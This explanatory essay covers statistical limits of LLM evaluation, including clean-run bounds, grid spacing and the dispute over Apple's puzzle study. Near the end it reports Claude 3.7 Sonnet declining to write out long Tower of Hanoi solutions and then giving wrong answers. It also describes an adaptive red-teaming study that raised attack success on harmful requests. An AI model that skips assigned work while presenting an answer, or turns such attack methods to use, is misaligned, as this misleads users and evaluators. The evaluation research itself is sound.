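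How much this matters depends on the aim. If the model also fails on 0.1% of all other inputs, missing the rare kind lowers the estimated failure rate only from about 0.11% to 0.10%. An evaluator comparing two models could accept that error. For an evaluator forecasting the worst case or mapping where the model fails, the rare kind is the most important thing to find.

An evaluator can partly test the assumption by holding out whole kinds of input, such as every rewording of certain requests, which is a harder and more relevant check than a random split. The evaluator can also check whether failures in ordinary random samples look like those the search or the altered model produced. This second check only works for failures common enough to appear in those samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that for the rarest outputs, even importance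 sampling over inputs often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero.

Comparing two methods helps when they rely on different assumptions. On the first task in the table, the straight line and the importance weights from the same batch differ by a factor of 100, so an evaluator would have known that something was wrong. But on task 502 at step 9, all three estimates are 8 to 24 times too low, even though they are within a factor of three of each other.

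## What can be concluded when no failure is found

A model that passes every test may still fail somewhere. The failures an evaluator can rule out depend on how they chose the tests and what else they know about the model.

### A clean run of random tests

Suppose a model's failure rate over some distribution of inputs is *p*. The chance that *n* independent random tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, a clean run rules out every failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

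(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

After 300 random tests with no failures, the model could still fail every time in a region that holds almost 1% of the inputs, or half the time in a region that holds almost 2%. Either would cause nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. If a region held exactly 1% of the inputs, 300 random tests would all miss it 4.9% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049.

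A test run with no failures is weaker evidence about future performance than it looks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of reliability from software engineering, the chance of no failures over a stated number of future tasks. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible before testing, 300 successes with no failures would give only about a 50% chance (301/601) that the next 300 tasks all succeed. That figure depends on the starting belief, so the paper reports a range of results calculated from a set of starting beliefs.

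*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) points out that the bound needs no assumption about how the model works. But it holds only for the distribution the evaluator sampled, and only if the tests are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. In a long conversation or an agent's task, one step affects the next, so the evaluator would have to count the whole conversation or task as a single test.

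An overall bound on the failure rate can also hide a high rate in one group of inputs. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each of 20 languages, with 95% confidence in all 20 claims together, an evaluator needs about 600 tests without a failure in each language, or 12,000 in total. Wu and colleagues prove that when nothing links the groups, the number of tests needed to estimate every group's failure rate grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

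### The detectable width of a clean grid

If the model always fails inside a region of width *w*, a regular grid with spacing *d* and a random start misses the region with probability 1 − *w*/*d*, by the formula given earlier. Setting this probability to 5% gives a detectable width of 0.95*d*. If the model fails only some of the time inside the region, more tests have to land there. As calculated earlier, five are needed if it fails half the time and fourteen if it fails one time in five.

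| Failure rate inside the region | Detectable width, one test per point | Detectable width, five tests per point |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.95 spacings | 0.95 spacings |
| 1 in 2 | 5 spacings | 0.98 spacings |
| 1 in 5 | 14 spacings | 3 spacings |
| 1 in 20 | 59 spacings | 12 spacings |

Widths above one spacing are rounded up here. The exact figure for a failure rate of one half with single tests is 4.4 spacings.

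A clean result means little to a reader who doesn't know these numbers. An evaluator who ran 200 tests on list reversal could write:

The model made no errors when tested once at every fifth length from 1 to 1,000, starting from a random length. This plan had at least a 95% chance of finding any unbroken range of 25 or more lengths in which the model fails half the time.

The sentence gives the range, the spacing, the number of tests per point, the detectable width and the assumed failure rate. The evaluator should also state the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools the model could use. If the evaluator dismissed some failures as chance after repeating the tests, the report should include those failures and the rule used to dismiss them.

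An evaluator learns very little about the overall failure rate from a grid with no failures, because a model's failures may not form an unbroken range. With a spacing of 10 there are ten possible grids, and a model that fails at nine of every ten lengths could pass every test on one of them. So an evaluator can't apply the 3/*n* rule to a regular grid, however many points it has.

One random test in each of *n* equal blocks keeps the 3/*n* bound. If the failure rates in the blocks are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that every test passes is the product of the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). For a given average failure rate, that product is largest when every block has the same rate, which gives the same (1 − *p*)^*n* as before. However, the detectable width for a region of certain failure rises from 0.95 to 1.55 blocks, because a region that straddles two blocks is the hardest to hit.

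### Why better-chosen tests cannot settle the matter

Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, even by choosing tests more cleverly, an evaluator cannot rule out the remaining failures without testing a large share of the inputs.

In their theorem, the inputs are all 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, and the model either succeeds or fails on each one. The evaluator can make *T* queries, choosing each based on earlier answers, and must estimate the number of failing inputs to within *M*. If *T*(2*M* + 1) is at most a quarter of the number of inputs, no method can do this with probability at least two thirds for every possible model.

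The proof takes five steps.

1. Toss a coin. On heads, the model is perfect. On tails, it fails on an interval of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random.
2. Take any fixed method of choosing queries. As long as every answer is a success, its queries are the same ones it would make of the perfect model.
3. Each query has only a small chance of lying in the random interval, and the *T* chances add up to at most a quarter.
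4. At least three quarters of the time, then, the evaluator of a failing model sees exactly what the evaluator of a perfect model sees, and has to give the same estimate.
5. The true counts are 0 and 2*M* + 1, so no single estimate is within *M* of both. The evaluator is therefore wrong at least three eighths of the time. Randomising the choice of queries doesn't help, because a random method is a mixture of fixed ones.

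If a failing interval covers 1,000 of a million inputs and is placed at random, the chance that 250 queries hit it is at most about 250 × 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 25%. An evenly spaced grid already reaches this limit, since its points are 4,000 inputs apart and its chance of a hit is 1,000/4,000, so no adaptive method could do better.

Even a simple failure can stay hidden. The faulty model only has to check whether an input lies between two numbers, which takes a very small circuit. Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for Boolean circuits and expect something similar to hold for transformers, the networks used in today's language models.

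This doesn't contradict the 3/*n* rule. The hidden interval is 0.1% of the inputs, and 250 random tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. The theorem implies that tests like these can't establish that a model never fails, or that it fails on no more than a handful of inputs.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

In the example, a thousand evenly spaced tests would be certain to hit the interval if it were at least 1,000 inputs wide. An evaluator who knows a region's minimum width can therefore space tests closely enough to guarantee finding a failure, provided that the model always fails inside the region.

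The best evidence that a language model's failure regions have a minimum width would come from testing every value in several parts of the range, on the same task and in closely related models. Even then, assuming a minimum width is risky wherever single values can matter. The failure on the fraction 2/7 and the failures at odd list lengths were each one value wide. The assumption is easier to defend for a continuous setting with no special values, such as the brightness of a picture.

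A limit on how fast success probability can change with length also gives a guarantee about the lengths between test points. Suppose the probability changes by at most 0.01 per unit of length and is at least 0.95 at every test point. If test points are 30 apart, every length between two of them is within 15 of a test point, so success probability can't fall below 0.80. But one test at each point can't establish the 0.95. To show it for all 34 points in a range of 1,000, with 95% confidence overall, the evaluator needs about 127 tests without a failure at each point, or more than 4,300 in total.

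There is some evidence for gradual change on repetitive tasks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on eight such tasks, including list reversal and addition, with about 200,000 prompts. They suppose that small errors in the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant parts of the text, add up until they cross a threshold and change the answer. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of independent directions in which errors can push the output. When *q* is 2, the formula for accuracy at length *c* reduces to

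*a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

On this curve, accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as length grows by a factor of 2.7, and no 10% increase in length lowers accuracy by more than about 0.07. If an evaluator could rely on that limit, a ratio grid with steps of 10% would miss only small drops in accuracy between test points.

The fit was very good in many cases, but it was systematically off in some and failed completely in one. It also doesn't carry over to counting. The bands that Dai and Fan measured typically have upper ends about 1.1 times their lower ends. *q* would have to be about 150 to produce them, but Raju and Netrapalli expect *q* to be small and found that it was in every case. And no useful limit on the rate of change would allow Qwen 2.5 32B's sudden drop between lists of ten and eleven words. An evaluator should therefore measure the rate of change on the task in question, including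 between immediate neighbours.

The third kind of assumption is a known rule that links the model's behaviour on different inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, but not whether it is the right one, five random tests will reveal a wrong one 97% of the time, and twenty will almost always reveal it.

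An evaluator who knows how a model receives its input can use that knowledge to draw conclusions about untested cases. If a model reads digits in groups of three and errors depend only on how many digits are left over, testing numbers with zero, one and two digits left over covers every case at a given level of difficulty. The evaluator would need to check this rule by using it to predict failures at new lengths. Conclusions can be firmer when a model solves a task by writing a program. The evaluator can then inspect the program or prove it correct, which settles every input that the same program will handle, although the model may write a different one next time.

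### Apple's puzzle study

A disputed study shows how hard it can be to infer an absence, in this case an absence of success. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They gave the models four puzzles, each at increasing sizes, and took 25 samples per size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle, which they took as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning.

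In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents have to cross a river in a boat with *k* seats. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for four or more.

With three seats in the boat, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the study had counted such cases as failures. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves that the similar puzzle of missionaries and cannibals has no solution in these cases. The result also applies to the actors' version, because any solution to that version would solve the missionaries' puzzle too. For four pairs and two seats, the proof lists all 26 permitted arrangements and shows that only ten others can be reached from the start,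 none of which is the goal. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limits from a separate check.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on only solvable cases, running each one ten times. The table shows both sets of results.

| Pairs | Seats | Solvable | Shojaee and colleagues | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues |
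|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Yes, in 11 moves | Most models collapse from here on | Little difficulty |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | Collapse | Hard |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | Collapse | Hardest case |
| 6 or more | 3 | No | Scored as failures, later removed | Not tested |
| Up to 100 | 4 | Yes | Not tested | Solved reliably |

The impossible cases were faulty items, so a score of zero on them carries no information about a model. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to cases with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their finding still holds because most of their models already fail at three pairs. That is a fair reply for those models, and Gemini's success at three pairs doesn't refute it. But only a few small cases remain as evidence of a limit.

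The choice of range caused a separate problem. The number of seats was a second parameter, but Shojaee and colleagues tied it to the number of pairs, so they tested only one line through a two-dimensional space. They didn't test puzzles with four seats, and far larger puzzles turned out to be easy with that many.

Those large puzzles have a simple solution. With four seats in the boat, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating until everyone is across. This moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without separating any actor from their agent. Gemini's success therefore shows that size alone doesn't make the puzzle hard, but it is weak evidence that Gemini can search for difficult solutions. Ten successes in ten runs would also be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

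Spacing had almost nothing to do with the dispute. The number of pairs is a whole number, so no test point can be added between three pairs and four. More tests along the original line would not have corrected either error.

### Thresholds created by scoring

Critics also disputed the results for another of the four puzzles, Tower of Hanoi. The model has to move a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, which takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. Shojaee and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if it contained a single wrong move. This scoring can make a steady error rate per move look like a threshold.

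*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) explains that if an answer has *k* parts and each is right with probability *s*, independently of the others, the average share of correct parts is *s* but the chance of a perfect answer is *s*^*k*. The table applies this to a model that gets 99% of moves right regardless of the number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Share of moves correct | Chance of a perfect solution |
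|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 99% | 86% |
| 5 | 31 | 99% | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 99% | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 99% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 99% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 99% | 0.6% |

The drop looks steep partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even testing every number of disks leaves increasingly wide gaps between test points when measured in moves.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. Eight disks take 255 moves and nine take 511, so if the error rate per move were constant, accuracy would fall from 18.2% to about 3%, and 25 samples would all fail 43% of the time. The zero at nine disks is therefore no evidence of a sudden collapse. Accuracy on smaller puzzles would be a better test, because the same error rate would give 81% with five disks, 66% with six and 43% with seven.

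Shojaee and colleagues also point out that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically comes at around move 100 of 1,023. They rightly take this as evidence that the models don't fail for lack of space to write, but a constant 1% chance of error on each move would also put the first mistake at about move 100.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every threshold. In Raju and Netrapalli's tests, which included Tower of Hanoi, independent errors at a constant rate fitted the results poorly. In counting, the measured bands are about twenty times narrower than such errors would produce under the same scoring.

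Researchers who study training have replied similarly to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that abrupt improvements come mostly from the choice of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores exam questions by the probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Improvement still begins only once the model's general error in predicting text has fallen to a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous score, their results form separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jump at the same point in training.

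An evaluator can check for this effect by scoring each step of the answers already collected. If the share of correct steps stays level while the share of perfect answers falls, the apparent threshold comes from the scoring. But a partial score can hide failures, which is a problem when the aim is to show that there are none. A model that gets 99% of moves right scores 0.99 with nine disks, although almost every solution it gives is wrong.

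### Failing to elicit a behaviour

A test can also miss a behaviour at a point that it covers, because the model may show the ability or failure only with a prompt, settings or tools that the evaluator didn't use. Spacing the test points more closely can't correct this.

The Tower of Hanoi results raised this suspicion. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the list of 32,767 moves. The programs were correct in nearly every case, though he ran only a few trials. The researcher Lawrence Chan repeated the original test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as he describes in the essay *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. From nine disks upwards, the model wrote that the full list would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong answer without working through the moves. The zero score at nine disks therefore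 reflected, at least in part, a refusal to do the work by hand.

Other evidence suggests that the difficulty was also real. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, and it still failed consistently at around eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt and saw no improvement. They also reject the use of programs, because they wanted to test whether the models can carry out the steps themselves. The results support the claim that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could not reliably write out hundreds of moves, but not the claim that they could not solve the puzzle. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment on "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly accept the drop in performance but argue that features of the experiment confound the explanation.

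Even the sampling settings can change the result. With eight disks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% when it sampled its words at random, but failed when it always chose the most probable next word. An evaluator who used only the second setting would have placed the limit one disk too low.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports how two leading models did at fixed test points on the same pool of circuit problems, with and without the ability to run code. Both did much worse on deeper problems without tools, but tools removed most of that decline. The study can't locate the depth at which the decline begins, because it included only ten tests per condition at the shallowest depth and the rest were concentrated on much deeper problems.

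When a behaviour is harmful, weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Evaluating Models with Task Elicitation*, gave one language model the results of an ordinary test of another and had the first write new questions aimed at the weaknesses it found. On 30 harmful requests, giving the first model examples of earlier successful attacks raised the attack success rate by 17% over a baseline with randomly chosen examples. Both conditions used the same requests, so changing the spacing between requests would not have revealed the difference.

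The 3/*n* bound and the detectable width apply only to the prompt, settings and tools that the evaluator used. If a model refuses a plainly worded request all 300 times it is tested, its rate of compliance with that wording is below 1%, but its response to a more skilfully worded request is still unknown.

An evaluator can tell the two problems apart by changing one thing at a time. If a different prompt at the same test point changes the result, the first prompt failed to elicit the behaviour. If the same prompt gives a different result at a neighbouring point, the grid was too coarse. If the budget is limited, the evaluator can first try several prompts and settings at a few points, then run the full grid with whichever brings out the behaviour most often.
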